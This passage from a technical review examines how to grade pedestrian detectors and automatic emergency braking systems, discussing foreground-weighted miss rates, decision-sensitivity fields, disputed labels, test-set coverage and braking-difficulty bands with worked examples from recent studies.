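Feifel and colleagues instead start from the braking distance of an AEB system at 30 km/h. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 0.4 s of processing time, the car travels 4 m before the brakes act and another 12 m while braking. They add a reserve of 2 m and the 4 m between the rear axle and the front of the car, for a total of 22 m. At that distance, a person 1.7 m tall appears about 190 pixels high. The 348 clearly visible pedestrians of at least this pixel height form the foreground, compared with 1,269 in the background.

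False alarms also differ in how much they affect braking. A second box around the same person, or a box of the wrong size, has little effect. A ghost detection, which corresponds to no pedestrian, can trigger unnecessary braking. The strictest version of the measure therefore includes only foreground pedestrians and, among false alarms, only ghost detections.

They trained 44 networks, eleven for each of four architectures. The table gives the average log-average miss rates:

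| Architecture | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last, and FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second. FPN-ResNet-50's confidence interval overlaps with the winner's, so the two may be equally good in the foreground. A team that chose by the usual measure would have rejected FPN-ResNet-50 for its errors on pedestrians who are mostly too far away to matter.

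Feifel and colleagues also look for the highest confidence threshold at which a network misses the fewest foreground pedestrians. At this threshold, 37 of the 44 networks found all 348, and the other seven missed at most one. The networks that found all 348 produced at least 0.48 ghost detections per image. At ten images a second, that is almost five ghost detections a second, which tracking or a radar would have to remove. Finding all 348 is also weak evidence of how well a network would detect new pedestrians. It is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.9% at 95% confidence, even before accounting for the fact that they chose the threshold on the same images.

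Which pedestrians count as foreground depends on the assumed braking. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 m instead of 22 m, and many background pedestrians move into the foreground. The pixel limit also assumes an adult. A child 1.1 m tall reaches 190 pixels only at about 14 m, so the same child at 20 m counts as background. Feifel and colleagues expect depth data to improve the separation of foreground from background.

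The comparison also leaves out a typical emergency, in which a child steps out from behind a parked car. The child is partly hidden, and the foreground category contains only clearly visible people. The scheme has separate categories for hidden pedestrians, but the results table omits them. Feifel and colleagues defend the focus on near, visible people by arguing that missing someone directly in front of the car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. This is true, but it does not settle how to grade a failure to detect a half-hidden person at 12 m.

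### Placing hypothetical objects before the planner

A fixed distance takes no account of what the car is already doing. If the system brakes fully for one pedestrian, missing a second person beside the first changes nothing. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, therefore test the braking decision directly. They insert a hypothetical object at a certain position, run the planner and note whether its action changes. The positions where it does form the decision-sensitivity field:

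$$Z(S)=\{x:\ \pi(S\cup\{o_x\})\neq\pi(S)\}$$

where $S$ is the set of detected objects, $\pi$ the planner and $o_x$ an object in state $x$. Building this field requires no image of the object, so it also covers places where the detector has found nothing.

Their main planner is a braking controller that calculates the deceleration needed to stop before each object within 1.2 m of the middle of the car's path and up to 80 m ahead. If the largest value is below 1.0 m/s², the car carries on. From 1.0 m/s² it slows down, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard.

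Stopping for a stationary object with no delay requires a deceleration of $v^2/2d$. At 50 km/h this exceeds 1.0 m/s² everywhere within the 80 m limit, so the field is the whole corridor while the road seems clear. Once the car is slowing down for something, only an object nearer than 27.6 m would change the action, so the field shrinks to that length. Once the car is braking hard, no stronger action exists, so the field is empty. A pedestrian missed at 15 m in the lane therefore counts in the first two situations but not the third, and the pedestrian at 80 m on the pavement never counts.

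Pham Cong and colleagues use the field to save computing time on the road:

1. Run the detector on a small version of the whole image and determine the braking action.
2. Find the image region that corresponds to the field. Add the boxes of the detections on which the current action rests, since one of them may be false.
3. Run the detector at higher resolution on these regions only, and replace the earlier detections there.
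4. Determine the action again. If it calls for new regions, go back to step 2.

For this controller, they prove that the final action is the same as if the detector had processed the whole image at the higher resolution. Objects outside the field each need less braking than the next threshold, so adding any number of them cannot raise the maximum required braking past it. The detections that justify the current action have all passed the higher-resolution check, so removing the others cannot lower that action. The proof assumes that the detector gives the same results on a section of the image as on the whole, and that the selected regions contain every object in the field. Both assumptions hold only approximately for real images.

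On three sets of recordings, the method used about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same action as the full high-resolution image in 97.5 to 98.7% of frames. It found 41, 51 and 75% of the objects that the small image had missed and that were the only reason to brake. For pedestrians and cyclists, the share was only 24 to 45%.

An engineer can also use the same field offline to grade recorded errors. These grades follow the actual braking decision more closely than any general weight does, but they inherit the planner's mistakes. A person walking towards the lane from 3 m to the side is outside the 1.2 m corridor, so missing them does not affect the grade until they are almost in front of the car. The probing is also approximate. Pham Cong and colleagues use a vehicle-sized object at a fixed speed on a grid of positions, and they acknowledge that this can overlook sensitive states.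 They describe their results as evidence about braking decisions, not about driving safety.

### The distance from which a detection is reliable

All the grades so far treat a detection as either present or absent. But a detector's confidence usually rises as the car approaches an object, and it must be high enough while the car still has room to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) record the distance at which confidence becomes high enough. They average the confidence of five detectors and require the average to reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the object, and to remain at least that high.

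The object is a stop sign, which the car approaches at 48 km/h in the CARLA simulator. For a reaction time of 1 s on dry asphalt, they set the stopping distance at 25.55 m. The first round of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, the position of the sun and objects that hide the sign, in 972 combinations. In many of them the confidence rose steadily and in time. Fog and low light did the most damage. In these four cases the confidence came too late:

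| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Sufficient from about |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | near 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, same ambulance | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Dusk, extreme rain, fog, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |

The AEB system from the earlier examples needs only 15.3 m at this speed, but the confidence comes too late even for that.

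The requirement that the confidence stay high makes a difference in the last case. The confidence first passes 0.75 at 19.5 m, which would be early enough for an emergency stop, but then drops and fluctuates until the car is 8 m away. A car that starts its final braking at 8 m passes the sign at about 39 km/h. The car stops in time if its controller keeps braking after the first confident detection, but not if the controller releases the brakes when the confidence drops.

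The result also depends on the assumed road surface. Vassilev and colleagues use the stopping distance for dry asphalt in all scenarios, including those with heavy rain, although they calculate 50.7 m for a wet road. Some of the rainy runs that passed would therefore fail if the wet-road distance were used. They say they fixed the distance to isolate the effect on perception, and that the threshold of 0.75 suits this scenario and is not a universal benchmark.

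For AEB, the most useful result of such a test is a margin in metres, calculated as the distance from which the detection stays reliable minus the stopping distance. With a stopping distance of 15.3 m, the margin is −1.8 m for the first case in the table and −7.3 m for the last. An engineer should calculate this margin with the detector and threshold that the car uses, because the average score of five networks can be low even when the network in the car gives a high score.

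### What an average can hide

Most driving requires no braking, so a grade averaged over all frames mainly measures how well the system avoids braking unnecessarily. In the study by Pham Cong and colleagues, the detector running on the small image led to the same action as the high-resolution reference in 92.7% of nuScenes frames, but its F1 score for braking episodes, judged against the human annotations, was only 42.4%.

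The same effect hides differences between good systems. The method with hypothetical objects agrees with the reference more often than shrinking the whole image to use similar compute. The advantage is 1 to 3 percentage points across all frames, 5 to 9 in frames that require braking, and 13 to 17 where the decisive object goes undetected in the small image.

The reference missed 31% of the braking episodes on nuScenes, so close agreement with it does not prove that a system brakes well. An episode also counts as found if the system brakes at any point in it, so braking in the last frame counts as much as braking in the first.

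Averaging a safety score over a recording can hide a serious error, even if the score drops sharply in the frames where the error occurs. Suppose the score of Volk and colleagues is 0.9 in 90 frames and 0 in the ten frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian ahead. The average is 0.81, which still falls in the top class, "excellent". Volk and colleagues and Gamerdinger and colleagues both defend using a single number because it makes systems easy to compare, but they state that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Kaul and colleagues instead report braking and steering separately, because a combined figure could obscure dangerous cases.

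Feifel and colleagues found that their own measure, the log-average miss rate, which covers nine thresholds, gives little weight to the range in which a network misses no foreground pedestrian. They therefore recommend reporting it with the miss rate and the number of ghost detections at the threshold the car would use.

For boundary cases, the failure rate is better calculated over the error-sensitive set, which contains the approaches where the outcome depends on perception. If 20 of 10,000 recorded approaches are in this set and the detector fails in five of them, the failure rate is 25% within the set and 0.05% overall. Only the first figure measures how the detector performs when braking depends on it. With only 20 approaches, that figure is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 49%. Calculating it also requires agreement on whether there was a pedestrian to detect.

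## Grading cases in which the correct label is disputed

Suppose the detector fails in five of 20 approaches, and in one of those failures the object labelled a pedestrian is a dark shape at the kerb that half of the annotators think is a litter bin. If it is a bin, the approach doesn't belong in the set, and the failure rate falls from 25% to 21% (four out of 19).

People disagree about labels for two reasons. Sometimes they disagree only about the word, as with the child on a kick scooter, and the car should brake whichever word is right. In other cases the object is distant or half-hidden, and nobody can see well enough to be sure whether it is a child, for whom the car should brake, or a bin, for which it should not.

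When labelers disagree about a case, a grader can leave it out, use the majority label, keep the spread of votes, or accept "uncertain" as an answer and grade what the car does next.

### Leaving the case out

Pedestrian datasets commonly leave disputed cases out of the score. The standard test on the Caltech pedestrian videos excludes everything labelled "person?" or "people", according to *In Teacher We Trust* (2016). Other datasets mark such places as "ignore" or "don't care" regions. The scoring rule in *WiderPerson* (2019) does not count a miss in such a region as a false negative or a detection that matches it as a false positive, so the detector's output there does not affect its score. CityPersons has about 13,000 of these regions alongside 35,000 labelled people, according to *Coupled Network for Robust Pedestrian Detection with Gated Multi-Layer Feature Extraction* (2019).

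*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) relabelled the Caltech videos and gave the same mark to crowds, posters, statues and any area where annotators could not rule out a person. A car must brake for a crowd in its lane and must not brake for a poster, so only the last group is in dispute. A dataset for testing AEB should record the reason for each mark.

Ignoring doubtful regions makes sense in training, and *CityPersons* (2017) reports that it improved the miss rate by about one percentage point. In a test, ignoring them removes many of the difficult cases. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) identifies small and occluded pedestrians as major challenges for detectors, and notes that the usual "reasonable" subset excludes them.

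### Going by the majority

A majority vote gives every case a definite label, so the usual measures can be used. But when opinion is nearly even, the label depends on who happened to vote. If 60% of all annotators would call a shape a pedestrian, a panel of eleven will still decide that it isn't one about a quarter of the time.

Better questions can prevent some disagreement among annotators. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) replaced "Is this a pedestrian?" with two questions, which asked whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. Eleven annotators answered each question. The probability of "pedestrian" is the share of "human" votes times the share of votes for standing, walking or running. If everyone agrees that the child on the scooter is human but only 40% choose "standing or walking", the probability is 40%.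 A braking test can use the first answer alone, which is undisputed in this case.

### Labels that are missing or wrong

Penquitt and colleagues used this procedure to recheck 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 pedestrians with no label and another 156 whose boxes had an IoU below 0.5 with the correct ones. These figures cover pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, with a probability of at least 50%. Raising the minimum probability to 80% leaves only 97 of the 228, so the annotators were far from unanimous about more than half of the unlabeled shapes. The original labels miss or misplace between 18 and 49% of the pedestrians, depending on how these criteria are set.

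Label errors like these lower a good detector's measured performance. A missing label makes a correct detection count as a false positive, and a misplaced box causes both a false negative and a false positive. If all the other labels are right, a perfect detector would have a recall of about 83% and a precision of about 66% on these images.

Checking every image again is expensive, so a team may have people review only the places a detector flags as suspicious. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall with a probability of at least 80%, one detector's predictions led reviewers to 186 of the 330 errors and another's led them to 260. Under looser criteria, this approach missed up to 66% of the errors. The most serious errors for AEB are pedestrians that both the annotators and the detector overlooked, because the test then doesn't count a miss. The cheapest review procedure, a single question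 with eleven votes, introduced more errors than it removed.

In 2026 the same group relabelled four datasets and rescored six detectors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, report these values of average precision, in percent, for the two driving datasets:

| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, corrected | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, corrected |
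|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

They describe the rankings as largely stable, which is true only for the other two datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC. These contain everyday photographs, and no detector moves by more than one place on either. Grounding DINO rises from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. It searches for objects named in a text prompt, whereas the three detectors whose performance collapses on KITTI had been trained on KITTI's original labels and had presumably learned to skip what the annotators skipped.

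Much of this reversal probably comes from a change in which objects count, not from mistakes. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, but only 4,933 of the 17,371 missing boxes in the training images were outside "don't care" regions. The corrected labels still lacked 11.6% of the visible objects in a sample of 600 KITTI images.

### Keeping the spread of votes

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer. In the 2026 study, every box received at least eleven votes, and some received 22, 33 or 44, mostly because annotators had found them doubtful. About half of the KITTI boxes received only eleven.

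Two or more classes tied for the most votes in only 30 of 65,711 boxes in KITTI and 42 of 69,478 in Cityscapes, or about one in 2,000. Disagreement could still be common, because a six-to-five vote is not a tie and eleven votes cannot split evenly between two answers.

Penquitt and colleagues score a detector by how closely its probabilities $q_c$ match the vote shares $p_c$ over all classes $c$:

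$$s=1-\frac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c|$$

When there are only two possible answers, the similarity score is one minus the difference between the detector's probability for an answer and the share of annotators who chose it. If six of eleven annotators (55%) see a pedestrian and the detector gives a probability of 90%, the score is 0.65. On COCO, even for correctly located detections, the average difference was between 25 and 75 percentage points, depending on the detector. When similarity replaces precision in the overall score, YOLOv8-L drops from second place to fourth.

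Soft labels avoid an arbitrary verdict, but eleven votes are a small sample. If six of eleven annotators see a person, the share among all annotators could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 79%. The score also penalizes a probability that is 0.3 too low as much as one that is 0.3 too high, although the low one may mean that a person in the lane is missed. The vote share measures people's opinion, which can differ from the probability that a person is there. In the 2025 study, shapes that experts rated "maybe" had an average soft label of 0.48. The two groups agreed well, but they were looking at the same picture and could both be wrong.

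### Accepting "uncertain" and grading the action

In both studies, annotators could answer that they couldn't solve the case. A detector can do the same, for example by outputting a prediction set that contains both "pedestrian" and "nothing". But if the grader always accepts "uncertain", the detector can pass every difficult case by giving that answer. An "uncertain" answer therefore needs a consequence, and for AEB the natural one is the action the car takes in response.

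Some actions are reasonable under either reading of a shape. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 25 m from the shape and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², for half a second. It is then 18.4 m away and needs 13.3 m to stop, which leaves a reserve of 5.1 m. If it had kept its speed, the reserve would be only 1.8 m. If the shape is a bin, the car has only lost about 5 km/h of speed.

This option is no longer available once the car is close. At 17 m, the car reaches its stopping limit of 16.2 m in about 0.06 s, which is less than the 0.1 s between frames at ten frames a second. The system then has to treat "uncertain" either as a pedestrian or as no pedestrian.

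### Ten disputed shapes

The ten cases in this invented example are boundary cases because at least one of ten annotators disagrees with the rest. Each shape is 25 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, in its lane or at the edge of it. Detector A is decisive and detector B is hesitant:

| Shape | Votes for "pedestrian" | Probability from A | Probability from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man half hidden by a van | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
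| Woman under a large umbrella | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cardboard advertising figure | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rubbish bag | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Child on a kick scooter | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Legs below a van door | 7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Figure against a low sun | 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dark shape at the kerb | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reflection on a wet road | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shape in a lorry's spray | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For the first option, the grader keeps only cases on which at least eight annotators agree. For the second, a probability of 0.5 or more counts as "pedestrian". The third uses the similarity score above.

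For the fourth, the car brakes fully if the probability is 0.7 or more, carries on if it is below 0.3, and slows down if it is in between, which counts as "uncertain". The right action is to brake for the man, the woman and the child, carry on for the advertising figure and the rubbish bag, and slow down for the other five. Braking is right for the child because annotators disagree only about which word applies.

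| Option | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave disputed cases out | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Majority label | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Soft label, average similarity | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Grade the action | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The detectors score the same when the disputed cases are left out. A scores better against the majority label, mostly because B puts several even cases just on the wrong side of 0.5. B scores slightly better against soft labels and clearly better when the action is graded, because with A the car drives on past four shapes that may well be people.

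The last score depends heavily on which actions count as acceptable. If full braking is also acceptable for a disputed shape, A's score rises to 6 of 10. If the shapes are 17 m away and "uncertain" means full braking, B makes the car stop for the child, but also for the cardboard figure and the reflection. A team therefore has to decide which actions are acceptable before it sees any results. Grading the action is still the best of the four options for AEB, and recording the vote shares lets others apply a different rule.

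### Using people's own recognition as the standard

Another approach is to test how a vision component handles changes to an image, without using the label. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require the component to handle any change that does not impair human recognition. If people can still recognize a car through frost on the lens, the component should too.

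To measure the limit, they defined a scale, $\Delta_v$, for how much a picture has changed. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise, it is one minus an established measure of how much visual information survives. They altered pictures in eight ways, including blur, noise, frost and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 ms each and chose between "car" and "not a car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

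Hu and colleagues sorted the altered pictures by $\Delta_v$ to find the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.48 for random colour changes and 0.98 for blur.

The limit leads to two requirements. Within it, the component's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original pictures, and its answers must stay the same as often as they do under minimal changes. The second requirement needs no correct label, so a team can apply it to shapes that annotators cannot agree on. (A component that always gives the same wrong answer meets it perfectly, so it cannot stand alone.)

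The test draws batches of pictures, alters each by a random amount within the limit, and estimates the loss of accuracy $\Delta m$ and its standard error $\sigma$. The component passes with 95% confidence if

$$\Delta m+1.645\,\sigma\le 0$$

None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements at this confidence. Some failures were substantial, such as one network's drop in accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3% on low-resolution pictures when the contrast changed. Others may be due to chance. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 percentage points under added noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The test is so strict that a network with no true loss would pass only about one time in twenty. Allowing a small loss, such as one percentage point, would make the result more informative.

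A driver usually has longer than 200 ms to look, so people's true tolerance is probably higher than the measured limit, and the requirement should be stricter. The limit also depends on the number of participants, because in a small experiment only a large drop is statistically significant. The experiment was about cars, and Hu and colleagues say that the data can be reused only for pictures of the same kind, so a team building AEB would have to repeat it with pedestrians at different distances.

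### When people cannot see the pedestrian either

One objection is that a system may need to detect what people can't see. If no participant can see a pedestrian in dark clothes, the human standard doesn't require the detector to find that pedestrian, even though a driver is likely to need help in that situation. A system that recognizes only what an attentive driver recognizes can help when the driver is distracted, but not when it is too dark for the driver to see.

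Hu and colleagues treat human ability as a minimum, which answers part of the objection. The rest of the requirement has to come from the stopping distance, which does not depend on how far anyone can see. If the camera cannot detect a pedestrian at that distance, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

The objection also applies to labels. People cannot correctly label a pedestrian they cannot see, and a panel might agree unanimously that the road is empty when someone is hidden from view. A grader can get the correct label from other evidence. The annotators in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* could watch the whole video, so a later frame could show them what was in an earlier one. In a staged test with a mannequin, the engineers know what is there because they put it there. Such evidence establishes whether a pedestrian was present, but the panel's vote shares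 remain useful because they show how much anyone could have known from the image at the time.

### Checking that the test set has enough difficult cases

None of these grades is worth much if the test set contains only a few difficult cases. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a way to check this. An engineer defines slices, which are subsets of the data such as night scenes or pedestrians near vehicles, and gives each a weight $w_i$. The weight is higher if a miss would be severe, if the condition is common and hard for the detector, and if good average results could make people trust the system too much. The risk score of an image $x$ is

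$$r(x)=\sum_i w_i z_i(x)+\lambda u(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to slice $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $u(x)$ is an optional term for signs of uncertainty. The team examines the images with the highest scores and reports how well they cover each slice.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images, with a language model suggesting slices for manual review, and selected 200:

| Slice | Weight | Share of all images | Share of the 200 selected |
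|---|---|---|---|
| Person near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

An image counted as a failure if it belonged to a slice and the detector missed a pedestrian in it. Of the images the method selected, 98.5% were failures, compared with 34.0% of those selected at random. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to no slice and could not count as failures. Random selection could therefore reach only about 37% on average. The detector, a very small version of YOLOv8, also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image in a slice would have been a failure.

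The coverage figures are more useful. The whole collection had only two night images, and selecting from it cannot add more. Hüger's rule is to report the result anyway and state that the evidence for night is weak. The paper sets no minimum sample size, but a team can calculate one. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a slice is below 5%, the team needs at least 59 independent pedestrians in that slice and no misses.

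Two of the paper's choices affect disputed shapes. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles come from a detector's output, so an image may get no tag if the detector misses everyone in it. The scoring also excludes objects that the annotators marked as unclear. A team could correct both by tagging images from the annotators' votes and treating cases of disagreement as a separate slice. That slice would need at least 59 cases, so the ten shapes in the example above would be far too few.

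## Grading the complete braking function near its physical limit

A team can score a detector on thousands of images but can test a complete car in only a few dozen track runs or a few hundred simulator runs, so the grade depends largely on which runs the team chooses. As in the search for decisive perception errors, the informative runs are those that some systems can pass and others fail.

### Difficulty bands

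*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts most test cases into five bands by how hard the car has to brake to avoid a collision. The bands are trivial, low-risk, medium-risk, high-risk and infeasible.

Most of the limits between bands come from recordings of human drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, give the values for a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. About 80% of the recorded braking was harder than 0.33 m/s², 10% was harder than 1.96 m/s² and 1% was harder than 3.78 m/s². The top limit of 7.06 m/s² is physical, because tyres cannot deliver more on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.72. The last column translates the bands into distances for a car at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.3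 s and a stationary pedestrian:

| Band | Deceleration needed | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.33 m/s² | over 296 m |
| Low-risk | 0.33 to 1.96 m/s² | 53 to 296 m |
| Medium-risk | 1.96 to 3.78 m/s² | 30 to 53 m |
| High-risk | 3.78 to 7.06 m/s² | 17.8 to 30 m |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 m/s² | under 17.8 m |

The earlier example of a pedestrian at 18 m only just counts as feasible. A pedestrian at 17 m counts as infeasible, although a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 16.2 m. The test therefore excludes the cases closest to the limit of a car that brakes well.

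The assumed delay matters as much as the friction. In the simulated tests, the car drove at 5 m/s, and the medium-risk and high-risk cases began with the pedestrian's crossing point at least 6.6 m ahead. A car that brakes immediately at that speed needs a deceleration of only 1.9 m/s² to stop within 6.6 m, which would make all of these cases low-risk. The risk calculation must therefore include a delay or a safety distance.

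### How many cases are enough

The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the high-risk band most densely. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Each passed case $c$ therefore covers a neighbourhood with the radius $1/\delta(c)$, where $\delta$ is the risk assigned to its band. High-risk cases cover less, so the test needs more of them. After $n$ passed cases the confidence is

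$$Conf(n)=1-\int_{C}p(A\mid c,\ c_1,\dots,c_n)\,q(c)\,dc$$

where $C$ is the region that the neighbourhoods cover, $p(A\mid\dots)$ is the remaining probability of a collision at $c$, and $q$ is a weighting that favours easier cases. The target is 95%.

This number depends almost entirely on the neighbourhood assumption. Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1 in their worked example. Taken literally, this makes the integral zero and the confidence 100% after a single case. The 95% is presumably the share of the scenario's parameter space that the neighbourhoods cover.

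The assumption is reasonable for a braking controller, whose behaviour mostly changes gradually with distance and speed, but much weaker for a learned detector, which can miss an object in one position and detect it in all the surrounding ones.

Without the assumption, an engineer can treat the cases as a random sample. If a system passes all $n$ independent cases, the failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence follows from $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

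| Cases passed without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These limits also require test cases that represent the traffic the car will meet, but a sample that deliberately favours hard cases does not represent that traffic. Failures are probably rarer in ordinary traffic, but the test cannot show how much rarer.

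### What the tested systems scored

Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test facility. They ran 783 cases covering 14 driving skills, each three times. The system failed a case if it had a collision in any run, and failed a skill if it failed any case for that skill.

Autoware passed six of the 14. For pedestrians at a crosswalk, it had no collision in 150 runs. For pedestrians who crossed elsewhere, it collided in 78 of 99:

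| Band | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 27 | 21 |
| Medium-risk | 27 | 24 |
| High-risk | 45 | 33 |

The high-risk band has the lowest collision rate, but the car avoided collisions there, and in the medium-risk band, only by driving past the crossing point before the pedestrian reached it. It avoided the pedestrian by yielding in only two of the 33 cases, both low-risk. A pass rule based on collisions alone counts avoiding a collision by luck as a success, so a test of AEB should also record whether the car braked and how much room it had left.

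Average deceleration can also be misleading because it doesn't show when the car braked hardest. In a right-turn scenario, 36 runs ended in a collision although the car's average deceleration was close to what the situation required. The car braked gently at first and reached its peak deceleration only in the last 1.4 s before contact.

The simulation gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so detector errors caused none of these collisions. The results describe the planner and controller with perfect perception. These runs provide half of the comparison used to find the error-sensitive set, which excludes any case that ends in a collision even with perfect perception. To grade perception, the engineers would have to repeat the remaining cases with the real detector.

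The only vehicle whose score includes perception is a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, which Liu and colleagues tested on the track. It drove at 20 mph towards either a dummy car turning left across its path or a dummy child crossing the road, and it passed all ten cases. The five passes with the child are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and Liu and colleagues present the runs only as a demonstration that the method works on a real track.

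### Who decides what was preventable

Collisions that no braking could prevent fall in the infeasible band and don't count against the car. Changing the definition of "preventable" changes the score even if the car stays the same, so the manufacturer should not choose the definition.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a careful and competent human driver as the reference. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated collisions. It attributes a collision to the driving system if the reference driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

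The share of these collisions attributable to the system varied with the reference model. It was 88.7% under the main one, the Fuzzy Safety Model from the regulation, 79.7% under a Japanese driver model, and 97.1% under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances. All three models classed 73.8% of the collisions as preventable and 2.2% as unpreventable. Their results differed for the remaining 24%.

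Xiao and colleagues interpret the 2.2% share as a sign that their generator rarely produces impossible situations. That reading is fair, but a regulator has to choose one reference, and a quarter of the verdicts depend on which one. The main reference also worked less well in roundabouts, where it attributed only 57.5% of the collisions to the system. This reference can only brake, which helps less against a vehicle approaching from the side.

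For AEB, a human reference is too lenient. Liu and colleagues use 1.5 s as a typical human reaction delay. Decelerating at 7.06 m/s² from 50 km/h, a driver with that delay needs 34.5 m to stop, while a system with a 0.3 s delay needs 17.8 m. Grading against a human reference would therefore excuse every collision with a pedestrian who appears between 17.8 and 34.5 m ahead, the range where automatic braking can help most.

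The physical limit is the better reference if it assumes the same delay and friction for every car. If testers used each car's own delay, fewer cases would count as preventable for cars with slow brakes. A regulator or an independent test body should set both values before the tests and also publish the results for excluded cases.

A fully automated car also chooses its own speed. If a child steps out 12 m ahead, the example car cannot stop in time at 50 km/h, but at 30 km/h it stops in 6.8 m. Excluding this case makes sense for AEB, because a human driver sets the speed. For an automated car, excluding it would hide the car's decision to drive too fast past a row of parked cars.

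### What unavoidable cases do to a score

Suppose that the collision is unavoidable in 40 of 100 test cases. A system that avoids all the other collisions scores 60%, and one that avoids 45 scores 45%. Without the unavoidable cases, the scores are 100% and 75%. The ranking is the same either way, so the unavoidable cases matter little as long as every system faces the same set. But if a third system is tested on a set with only ten unavoidable cases and avoids 70 of the other 90 collisions, it scores 70% and appears better than the first system, which avoided every collision it could.

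The distortion can also be negligible. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, where the car would be 0.5 to 2 s later. They compared the paths that six driving models planned with and without the object. The measured improvement in safety barely changed when they removed the cases in which even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision.

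The cars' speeds, which ranged from 5 to 40 km/h, help to explain this. A car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² can stop for an object 1 s ahead at any speed up to 58 km/h. For an object 0.5 s ahead, the limit is 29 km/h. Few of the cases were therefore unavoidable by this definition. With a delay of 0.3 s, the limit for an object 0.5 s ahead drops to under 12 km/h, and most of those cases become unavoidable.

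Even in the best result, 62% of the models' plans were unsafe with a standing pedestrian 2 s ahead. The inserted objects were easy to see, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. Two of the models even described the pedestrian in their written reasoning but mostly failed to act on it, a failure that testing detection alone would not have revealed.

Cases where a collision is unavoidable are still worth running, because braking reduces the impact speed, as it did for the pedestrian at 15 m. Theodoridis and colleagues separately report the change in contact speed for cases that end in a collision whether or not there is a reaction. An AEB test could report this change for the infeasible band and exclude those cases from the pass rate.

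### The official tests

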